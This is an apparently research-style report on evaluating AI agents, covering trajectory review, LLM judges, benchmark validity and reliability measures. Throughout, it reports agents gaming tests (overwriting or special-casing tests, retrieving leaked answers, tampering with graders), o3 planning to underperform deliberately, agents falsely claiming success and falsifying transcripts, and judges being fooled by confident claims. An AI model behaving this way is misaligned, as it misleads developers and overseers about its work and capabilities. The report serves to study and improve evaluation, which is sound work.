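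Cao and colleagues found many corrupt successes on these same airline tasks. The benchmark's grading is therefore too harsh on some tasks and too lenient about how agents behave on others, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Log review also revealed a difference between two models with about the same pass^5. In the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent fails the task whether it issues an improper refund or never finds the booking, but only the refund costs the airline money.

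### Objections to reviewing the route

Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced, not its path, based on experience with tests that required an exact sequence of tool calls. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice because a model may take an unexpected but entirely correct route. It recommends a looser check, such as having a language model judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely. The risk of penalizing correct but unexpected routes is a good reason not to compare runs with a single reference path, but a much weaker reason not to check for a short list of forbidden actions. For example, a rule against editing the tests still allows every honest way of fixing a bug.

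Some people argue that an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has still shown a capability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that an agent that succeeded once may fail after a small change in the environment. Whether it does depends on the shortcut. An agent that finds a faster algorithm can use it again, but one that finds an answer file can't rely on one where none exists. The evaluator needs to review the trajectory to know which kind of shortcut the agent took.

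Cost is a more practical objection to reviewing trajectories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used roughly $400,000 of model access, mostly to study about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages. The investigators still had to rely heavily on AI readers, which they described as often unreliable.

Most reviews are far smaller than that. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a judge needs to read a transcript only a few times, while the agent must process its growing record at every step. An evaluator can also start with checks that need no language model. *DynSTEER* divides a run into stages, applies fixed rules first and uses a language model only where a stage looks weak or uncertain. It also stops runs that seem beyond recovery, which saved 17.7% of the agents' steps on one benchmark and 8.4% on another,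 though some of the stopped agents might have recovered.

Another objection is that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. An explanation that describes a legitimate method is therefore weak evidence that the agent used one, though an admission of misconduct is much better evidence. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. An evaluator who saw only the final score couldn't tell deliberate wrong answers from ignorance.

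Agents' reports of their own work are unreliable too. Sediqin and colleagues regraded five models' work on 97 professional tasks and compared the results with the models' closing messages. They confirmed false claims of success on 17 tasks for Claude Opus 5 and 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. About half of Sonnet's were milder overstatements, such as saying that all checks had passed when its own numbers fell short. The comparison doesn't show whether the models knew their reports were false.

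Even the record of an agent's actions can be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An evaluator can reduce this risk by having the environment keep a separate log that the agent can't alter.

### How accurate model judges are

Lù and colleagues had experts label web agents' runs, then tested 12 LLM judges against those labels. GPT-4o was the most precise judge, but only 69.8% of the runs it passed were successful. It recognised 83.1% of the successful runs, while the benchmarks' own rules recognised 55.9%.

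The judge was too generous where the rules were too strict. These are success rates on WebArena, the simulated websites:

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge's scores were closer to the experts' than the rule-based scores were for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but slightly further off for Llama 3.3 and much too high for Qwen2.5-VL. That last error put Qwen ahead of GPT-4o, although the experts scored Qwen nine points lower.

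Judges did much worse when Lù and colleagues asked them whether an agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects. GPT-4o mini caught 71% of the runs with such actions, but only 7% of its flags were correct. This implies that it flagged about 700 of the 1,106 test runs, although only about 72 contained such actions. Flags assigned at random would have been correct almost as often.

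Many of the errors happened because a judge accepted the agent's false claims. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

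Later work has found the same weakness. Sediqin and colleagues cite research by Advani and colleagues (2026) on agents that falsely claim success, in which judges put too much weight on confident language. Given one false claim and one true claim, the best judge would have identified the false one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Flynt (2026), *GroundEval*, two leading models scored a plausible answer at least 0.85 out of 1, although the agent had never opened the document the answer depended on. Some of ImpossibleBench's monitors similarly accepted an agent's excuse for cheating.

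Judges have done better with narrower questions. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of GPT-5's flags by hand and confirmed 87% to 100% of them, depending on the rule. They did not measure how many cases GPT-5 missed, because that would have meant reading many long transcripts in full.

Sediqin and colleagues tested their program for both false accusations and missed cases. The program traces each value in an agent's answer to see whether it came from a command the agent ran, a file it read or text it typed. If the origin is still unclear, GPT-5.5 votes three times, and a majority must agree before the run counts as gamed. The researchers checked by hand all 63 runs by two of the models that had been counted as gamed, and confirmed every verdict. They then planted correct answers in runs that the program had cleared. It caught 36 of 38 when nothing in the run had produced the value, but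 only 2 of 45 when the agent's code had printed it. An agent that invents a number and passes it through a script will therefore usually escape this check.

The better results may be due as much to newer models as to narrower questions, and none of these studies separates the two. But a person can also check the answer to a narrower question more quickly. For example, it is easier to check whether a number appears in a command's output than whether the agent did a good job.

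### Outcome and process feedback in mathematics

Before agents were common, researchers compared training models with feedback on outcomes and with feedback on reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems. Outcome feedback depended only on whether the model's final answer was right. For process feedback, the model either imitated solutions written by people or learned from people's judgements of each step.

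Some versions also used a reward model, a second model trained to rate solutions. People then checked the reasoning behind answers that were correct:

| Feedback | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcomes, with a reward model choosing the answer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcomes, with a reward model also guiding training | 13.8% | 5.5% |
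| Human solutions, with a reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, with a reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The common summary that the two kinds of feedback give similar answers but different reasoning comes from the first two rows. With outcome feedback, the model got the right answer by faulty reasoning on about 15% of all problems (76.5% × 19.8%), versus about 9% for the model that imitated human solutions. A grader that checked only the answers would have measured a difference of 1.2 points between the two models.

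The reasoning figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a step counts as faulty only when both raters say so, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. Under the same two rules, the 11.4% falls to 4.8% or rises to 18.0%.

The model in the fourth row never learned from human reasoning, apart from five worked examples in its prompt, yet its reasoning was nearly as good as that of the models that did. The reward model had learned only from final answers, but its ratings matched people's judgements of the steps better than they matched the answers. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and thought it might be specific to their dataset. It probably happened because bad arithmetic seldom produces the right whole number, so correct answers are a good guide to correct steps. They would not be a good guide in a coding task with weak tests or a copy of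 the solution in the files.

Process feedback had a clearer advantage on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained a model to judge candidate solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. With feedback on each step, their model solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome feedback at about 8%. This result doesn't contradict that of Uesato and colleagues, who used easier problems and fewer than 10,000 step labels, compared with 800,000 for Lightman and colleagues.

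Human labels on that scale are expensive, so researchers have since looked for automatic ones. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method, in which a model completes a solution many times from a given step:

value of a step = completions that reach the correct answer / all completions

If six of eight completions from a step reach the correct answer, the step scores 0.75. This gives feedback on every step without a human reader, but the scores are based only on final answers, so they have the same blind spots as the outcome grader. If an agent opened a file containing the answer, nearly every completion from that point would be correct, and the step would score close to 1.

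### Using review to measure and using it to train

A reviewer who only measures a finished model has no effect on what the model learned. But if the reviewer's verdict is part of the reward, training favours every run the reviewer approves, including runs where the reviewer missed cheating.

In an invented example, an agent cheats openly in 10% of its runs and covertly in 1%, and a reviewer catches 95% of the open cheating but only 10% of the covert cheating. The agent is still rewarded for the cheating the reviewer misses, which is open in 0.5% of all runs and covert in 0.9%. Covert cheating is one-eleventh of all the cheating but almost two-thirds of the cheating that is rewarded. Further training could therefore teach the agent to hide its cheating, without anyone intending it.

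Review during training can still work well by the measures available. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training coding agents with a filter for faulty tasks and a monitor that looked for cheating in the trajectories. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of passes obtained by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all runs, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer watching only that total would have thought the training had made the agent worse.

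A fall in detected hacking is more convincing when a reviewer not involved in the training confirms it, because an agent that learned to fool the monitor would also have a low detection rate. METR had the same concern about future models that appear to cheat less than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays reliable as models improve. In its web design example, models could exploit judges that only read the code by writing longer code. The team replaced these with a judge that opens the finished page in a browser and tries it out. Developers can apply the same idea to trajectory review by updating the monitor as agents change and keeping a separate monitor for measurement.

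### Better checks of the result

Stronger checks, the simplest being held-out tests, can catch some false credit without anyone judging the whole trajectory. In EvilGenie, these tests kept special-cased solutions from passing, but they also failed some honest attempts and missed flaws they shared with the visible tests.

Flynt's *GroundEval* checks what evidence an agent saw. One of its questions asks whether an employee called Morgan could have known on 5 March, from the records she could open, that a customer was likely to leave. A report describes this risk, but it is dated 12 March. An agent that relies on it may describe the company's situation correctly but be wrong about what Morgan could have known a week earlier. A program checks the agent's searches and the documents it opened against the dates and access rules, so no language model has to judge whether the answer sounds right.

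*GroundEval* gives separate scores for the answer and the evidence, then combines them. When the question is whether something never happened, such as whether anyone wrote a report after an incident, the evidence counts for 70% of the combined score. An agent that answers "no" correctly without looking in any of the required places would get at most 30%.

This is still process review, but it doesn't prescribe a route. An agent can search in any order as long as it covers the right places and stays within its permissions. Someone has to specify those places and permissions for each kind of question, and a person has to correct the software's draft. The log also can't show whether the agent used a document after opening it.

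For code, an evaluator can ask whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Whitfill and colleagues in which maintainers would not have merged half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. *FrontierCode 2.0*, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, bases its grading on this question.

A maintainer may reject a patch because it is hard to read, doesn't fit the project's style or will be difficult to maintain, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. These are still good reasons not to use the code, and tests can't detect most of them.

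Neither merge-based grading nor stronger tests can replace review of the route, since a fix copied from the original developers would probably satisfy both.

### Which runs to review

Many audits review only the runs that passed, as Scale AI's two-judge audit of SWE-bench Pro did. That is sensible if the only concern is false credit, but it can make the estimated success rate less accurate. In the invented example at the start of this report, the grader passed 60 of 100 runs, 10 of them unsound, and failed eight sound ones, so the true success rate was 58%. Reviewing only the passes would lower the score from 60% to 50%, which is further from the truth, because it would remove the 10 unsound passes without restoring the eight sound runs that failed.

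Which runs to review also depends on the question. The Qwen Team found that its agent solved 60.0% of its training tasks overall, but only 41.5% when it tampered with the evaluation software and 72.3% when it retrieved a solution. It tampered in 8.3% of runs and retrieved a solution in 4.3%. Evaluators can measure how much cheating inflates the score by counting it among passing runs, but to find out how often an agent tries to cheat, they also have to review failed runs.

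A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the share of unsound runs if the reviewers' labels are accurate. If people read 100 random runs and find ten unsound, the estimate is 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. But a sample can easily miss rare events. If an agent deletes a database in one run in 200, a sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing no deletions. For rare harms like this, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a search designed to miss as little as possible, since people can quickly dismiss the false alarms.

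Most evaluators will want to combine the two. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 passes, of which 50 are unearned, and a judge catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 4% of the others:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unearned passes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Earned passes | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Only about half of the flags are right, even though the judge is wrong about less than 5% of the runs. A person who reads all 78 flagged runs can remove the false alarms but will still miss the ten unearned passes that the judge cleared. Reading some of the cleared runs is the only way to estimate how many the judge missed, and it takes a large sample. A sample of 100 would contain about one unearned pass on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none.

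### Gates and separate process scores

The evaluator can use the verdicts to change the score or report them alongside it. A hard gate, like the six checks that Cao and colleagues applied to customer-service runs, turns a pass into a fail if any check finds a breach. Each check adds false alarms, so if six independent checks each wrongly flag 3% of clean runs, about 17% of clean passes will fail the gate.

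Sediqin and colleagues keep the original score and report their findings next to it. They check whether regrading the saved work gives the same result, whether the agent reached its answer legitimately, whether its closing claim was true, and whether five repeated runs end in the same band (pass, partial or fail). On Agents' Last Exam, the professional tasks mentioned earlier, only 19 of 84 passes (23%) cleared all four checks, compared with 76 of 180 (42%) on Terminal-Bench.

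These percentages don't estimate how much work was honest, because an agent can honestly earn a pass that it can't reliably repeat. On Terminal-Bench, 68 of the 180 passes failed the repetition test, and this was often a model's most common problem. The four results are reported separately, so readers can see which passes failed on repetition, whereas a gate would have reduced the results to a single fail.

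Regrading and repetition, which need no judge to decide the individual case, accounted for 77% of the rejected passes on Agents' Last Exam and 87% on Terminal-Bench. Most of the rejections therefore depend less on a judge's opinion, but this approach may not save money, since the evaluator has to run every task five times.

A gate is most defensible when the breach is serious and a program can detect it reliably, such as a payment made without the required approval or a change to the test files. Vaguer faults, such as poor planning or too little checking, are safer to score separately, so that a developer can investigate them without the agent failing because a judge disliked its style.

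## What an outcome score supports about capability and reliability

How much review an evaluator needs depends on what people will conclude from the score. A pass rate of 60% could lead someone to believe any of these four claims, listed roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

| Claim | What the evaluator must add to the pass rate |
|---|---|
| The agent can produce the required final state under the test's conditions | A description of those conditions and evidence that the grader is accurate |
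| The agent has the skill that the tasks should test | Evidence of how it passed and why it failed |
| The agent will succeed again | Repeated runs, altered conditions and tasks that resemble the intended work |
| The agent will succeed in an acceptable way | A check of every run for broken rules and harm, with a measure of severity |

### Validity belongs to a claim

In educational testing, a test's validity depends on what its scores are used to conclude. A mathematics exam score may be good evidence that a student knows algebra but poor evidence that the student will make a good engineer. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) describes a two-step, argument-based approach. The people using the score first state what they want to conclude from it, as a chain of inferences that starts from the observed performance. They then weigh the evidence for and against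 each inference.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to machine learning. Following Kane, they compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because one failed inference can leave the conclusion unsupported even if the others hold. One of their examples is ImageNet, a benchmark for labelling images. When other researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores therefore support claims about which model is better more strongly than claims about how accurate a model is. Agent benchmarks don't always support claims about ranking either. In the customer-service tests, Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-K2-Thinking swapped places on the retail tasks when the grading also counted rule violations.

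Different people often supply the evidence for different inferences, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns that those inferences may not hold when combined. For example, an evaluator can't use a cheating rate measured without internet access to correct a pass rate measured with it, even if both figures are sound.

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, guidelines published jointly by three American education and psychology organisations (AERA, APA and NCME), refers to evidence about how test-takers reach their answers as "evidence based on response processes". If a test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, it matters whether people reason about the problems or follow a procedure that works only on those particular questions. An agent that writes code to special-case test inputs is doing the equivalent of following such a procedure.

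The Standards don't require this evidence in every case. Sometimes several methods lead to a correct solution, and the person using the score cares only whether the test-taker solved the problem. Someone who wants a working patch can ignore how the agent wrote it unless they also want to infer debugging skill, which requires evidence that the agent debugged.

### Task validity and outcome validity

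Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide the link between skill and score into two parts:

agent has the skill ⇔ agent completes the task ⇔ grader passes the run

Task validity, the link between skill and task completion, holds if an agent can complete the task when it has the skill and only then. Outcome validity, the link between task completion and a passing grade, holds if the grader passes all completed tasks and nothing else. Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into a list of design checks, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found task validity flaws in seven and outcome validity flaws in seven.

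CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites, could give passing scores to attacks that had failed. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns something from the delay. The grader only searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in a query, even if it never ran. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

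SWE-Lancer, a set of software tasks, failed on task validity because an agent could score 100% without completing any task. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent didn't need the password to overwrite them with a test that always passes.

Faults can lower scores too. In the browser section of OSWorld, changes to real websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which made one agent's score 28 points too low.

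In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged. An agent that sends only empty replies passes all of these tasks and so scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent running on GPT-4o. Suppose a better agent passes 30 of the 50 airline tasks, including all 19 in which nothing should change. It made the right changes in only 11 of the other 31 (35%). Publishing the do-nothing score next to the agent's would help readers notice how much of the agent's score could come from tasks that require no changes.

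A grader written in code gives the same verdict every time, but this doesn't make its rule a good test of the skill. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes this point about several well-known agent benchmarks and concludes that a score of 82% doesn't mean an agent has 82% of the intended capability.

### What a single pass proves

If the grader is accurate, one pass proves that an agent can produce the required state under the conditions of the test. When the skill is dangerous, such as breaking into a network, one success may be all an evaluator needs. El Filali and Bedar (2026) therefore go too far when they write, in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, that a single correct output "proves nothing" about an agent.

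An outcome score supports a claim about a model under specific conditions, including the software around it, its tools, its budget and its internet access. Opus 4.8's two scores in Cursor's audit, with and without access to leaked answers, are each correct for their own setup.

An outcome score is evidence only about what the grader checked. In an example from *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), the grader looks at a figure but not the records behind it, so the score is no evidence about the records.

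### Bounds on skill

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. By this definition, an agent that copies an answer hasn't shown whether it has the capability, because it may never have tried to do the task honestly.

This uncertainty puts limits on what a pass rate can establish. Let P be the pass rate, u the share of passes that are unearned, and S the share of tasks that the agent could have passed by using the intended skill. For now, count every fail as inability. The agent earned its pass on P(1 − u) of the tasks. On a further Pu it passed without earning it, and it might have been able to do all of those tasks honestly or none of them. So:

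P(1 − u) ≤ S ≤ P

If the pass rate P is 0.60 and the unearned share of passes u is 0.40, the agent earned passes on 36% of the tasks. It may or may not have been able to earn the passes it got on another 24%, so its skill on these tasks is somewhere between 36% and 60%. Counting unearned passes as fails gives the bottom of this range, and counting them as passes gives the top. The lowest and highest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ in the same way.

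To narrow the range, the evaluator can close the shortcut and rerun the tasks with unearned passes. If the agent now earns a pass on a share r of them, then:

S = P(1 − u) + Pur

If r were three-quarters, roughly what Cursor's audit implies for Opus 4.8, S would be 0.54. On a 100-task benchmark, this would mean rerunning only 24 tasks.

False penalties raise the upper bound. If v is the share of failed runs in which the work was sound, the upper bound becomes P + (1 − P)v. In the example, 40% of runs failed. If a tenth of those were sound, the bound rises from 0.60 to 0.64.

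The lower bound may also rise, depending on what went wrong. If the agent finished the task but the grader rejected its correct result, the run demonstrates the skill and counts toward both bounds. If the agent stopped one step short, it may not have been able to take that step, so the run raises only the upper bound.

| What reviewers have established (P = 0.60) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
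| Nothing beyond the pass rate | 0 | 0.60 |
| 40% of passes were unearned | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Also, 10% of fails were near misses | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Or, 10% of fails were correct work that the grader rejected | 0.40 | 0.64 |

These bounds assume that the reviewers found every unearned pass. Suppose they confirmed that 40% of the passes were unearned, but their method catches only four out of five such passes. The true share is then 50%, and the lower bound in the second row falls to 0.30.

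The bounds also limit comparisons between agents. If a second agent passes 50% of tasks and 5% of those passes are unearned, its range is 0.475 to 0.50. It is ten points behind the first agent on the leaderboard, but its range lies inside the first agent's range of 0.36 to 0.60, so either agent could have more of the skill.

Counting every fail as inability is often wrong. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which models refused a task, or stopped working on it without explanation, and the benchmark recorded a fail. They also cite a scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks that caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the agent might have been able to do any task it failed, it might be able to do them all, whatever its pass rate. An evaluator testing for a dangerous skill therefore can't treat the pass rate as a ceiling on ability, because the agent might decline to use the skill or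 try to conceal it.

### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. A pass rate mixes the two, because an agent that is able to do a task can still fail if it tends to approach the task in the wrong way.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model them separately. For a capability, they use a standard formula from educational testing:

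chance of success = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, with a setting its steepness. More ability always helps. With a propensity, either too much or too little can cause a failure, so the formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

chance of success = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(h − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and h are the limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Suppose a system must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot has $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot has $200, the system can prefer red much more strongly and still choose correctly. The difference in its results doesn't come from its ability to compare numbers.

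Both kinds of measurement together predicted the models' results better than either alone. But the researchers deliberately induced the tendencies and wrote easy questions so that ability would not interfere, so the experiment is weak evidence about tendencies, such as cheating, that arise without prompting in long tasks.

When an agent can cheat, its score can depend on its propensity to cheat as well as its capability. When o3 searched a grader's memory for the answer to a chip-programming task, its high score didn't show that it could write the program. The search did show that it could find data another program was using, which would worry a security team. A low score can reflect restraint. An agent that follows the instructions in ImpossibleBench scores zero, and unwillingness to cheat may explain some of the passes that Fable 5.1 lost relative to Fable 5.

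An agent can also have a bad tendency without the skill to act on it successfully. Kirgis and colleagues mention a run in which o3 looked for a leaked solution but didn't find it. The run was correctly graded as a fail, but it was still an attempt to cheat.

### Whether the agent will succeed again

A very high pass rate is some evidence of repeatability. If an agent's true pass rate across tasks is P and attempts are independent, its chance of k successes in a row (pass^k), averaged over tasks, is at least Pᵏ. An agent with a 99% pass rate therefore has at least an 82% chance of passing a randomly chosen task 20 times in a row. At 60%, that minimum is about 0.004%, so the pass rate is almost no evidence of repeatability.

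Even a perfect measurement of repeatability applies only to the mix of tasks in the benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds at one kind of task 20% of the time and at another 80%. If three-quarters of the benchmark's tasks are the harder kind, the agent's pass rate is 35%. A company whose work has the opposite mix would see 65% from the same agent.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a broader idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They use twelve measures, grouped into four dimensions:

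| Dimension | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, kinds of action, order of actions and resource use across identical runs |
| Robustness | Success with and without tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence with its actual results |
| Safety | The agent's actions with a set of constraints, and the severity of any breach |

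They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 questions that require browsing the web and handling files. The other was a set of 26 τ-bench airline tasks that another group had checked for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, and then again with altered wording, tools and data formats.

The score for consistency of results on each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that passed. The measure should not depend on ability, so an agent scores 1 whether it passes all five attempts or fails all five. An agent that passes three of the five scores 0.04. With only five attempts, the score somewhat overstates consistency, because an agent with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would average 0.2 instead of 0.

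Accuracy rose substantially over two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Every model produced inconsistent results. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request.

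Predictability improved unevenly. Newer models' stated confidence was closer on average to their success rate, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. If an agent passes 60% of its tasks and always reports 60% confidence, its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

Responding to the objection that a capable enough agent is automatically reliable, Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but point out that models are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks. The objection has some force on benchmarks where scores are near the maximum, such as the repaired SWE-bench Pro. It has less force for robustness, because an agent can get every original task right and still fail when a task is reworded.

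The study also used only one agent program per benchmark, and some newer models may be more consistent than the ones it tested. GPT-6 Astra, released later, got the same result on every run for most of Thinkingbox's business tasks. Consistency isn't always desirable, though, because someone who uses an agent to brainstorm would not want the same ideas every time.

### Whether it will succeed acceptably

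Rabanser and colleagues describe two imaginary agents that manage files, each with 80% accuracy. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder. The other has twice deleted shared documents permanently and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. No company would consider the agents interchangeable, even though their pass rates are equal.

Their safety score takes severity into account:

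safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach × average severity of those breaches)

A language model checks for breaches and rates each as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). In the τ-bench tasks, the newest models had far fewer breaches than older ones, and the most common breaches were wrong charges or refunds.

This score can be the same for an agent with frequent minor breaches and one with rare severe breaches. An agent with a minor breach in 20% of tasks scores 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.95, and so does one with a severe breach in 5% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, so readers can tell the two agents apart. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would have an excellent average.

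For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds the dimensions of recoverability (how well things can return to normal after a failure) and governability (how well people can keep the agent under control).

A company needs more of this evidence when no person checks the agent's work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a programmer who reads every change, but would be a poor choice for issuing refunds unattended.

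For unattended work, the evaluator also needs many more runs. If an agent commits no severe breach in 130 independent runs, the true rate of severe breaches could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 at the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a severe breach, and a person or a program would have to check the trajectory of each one.
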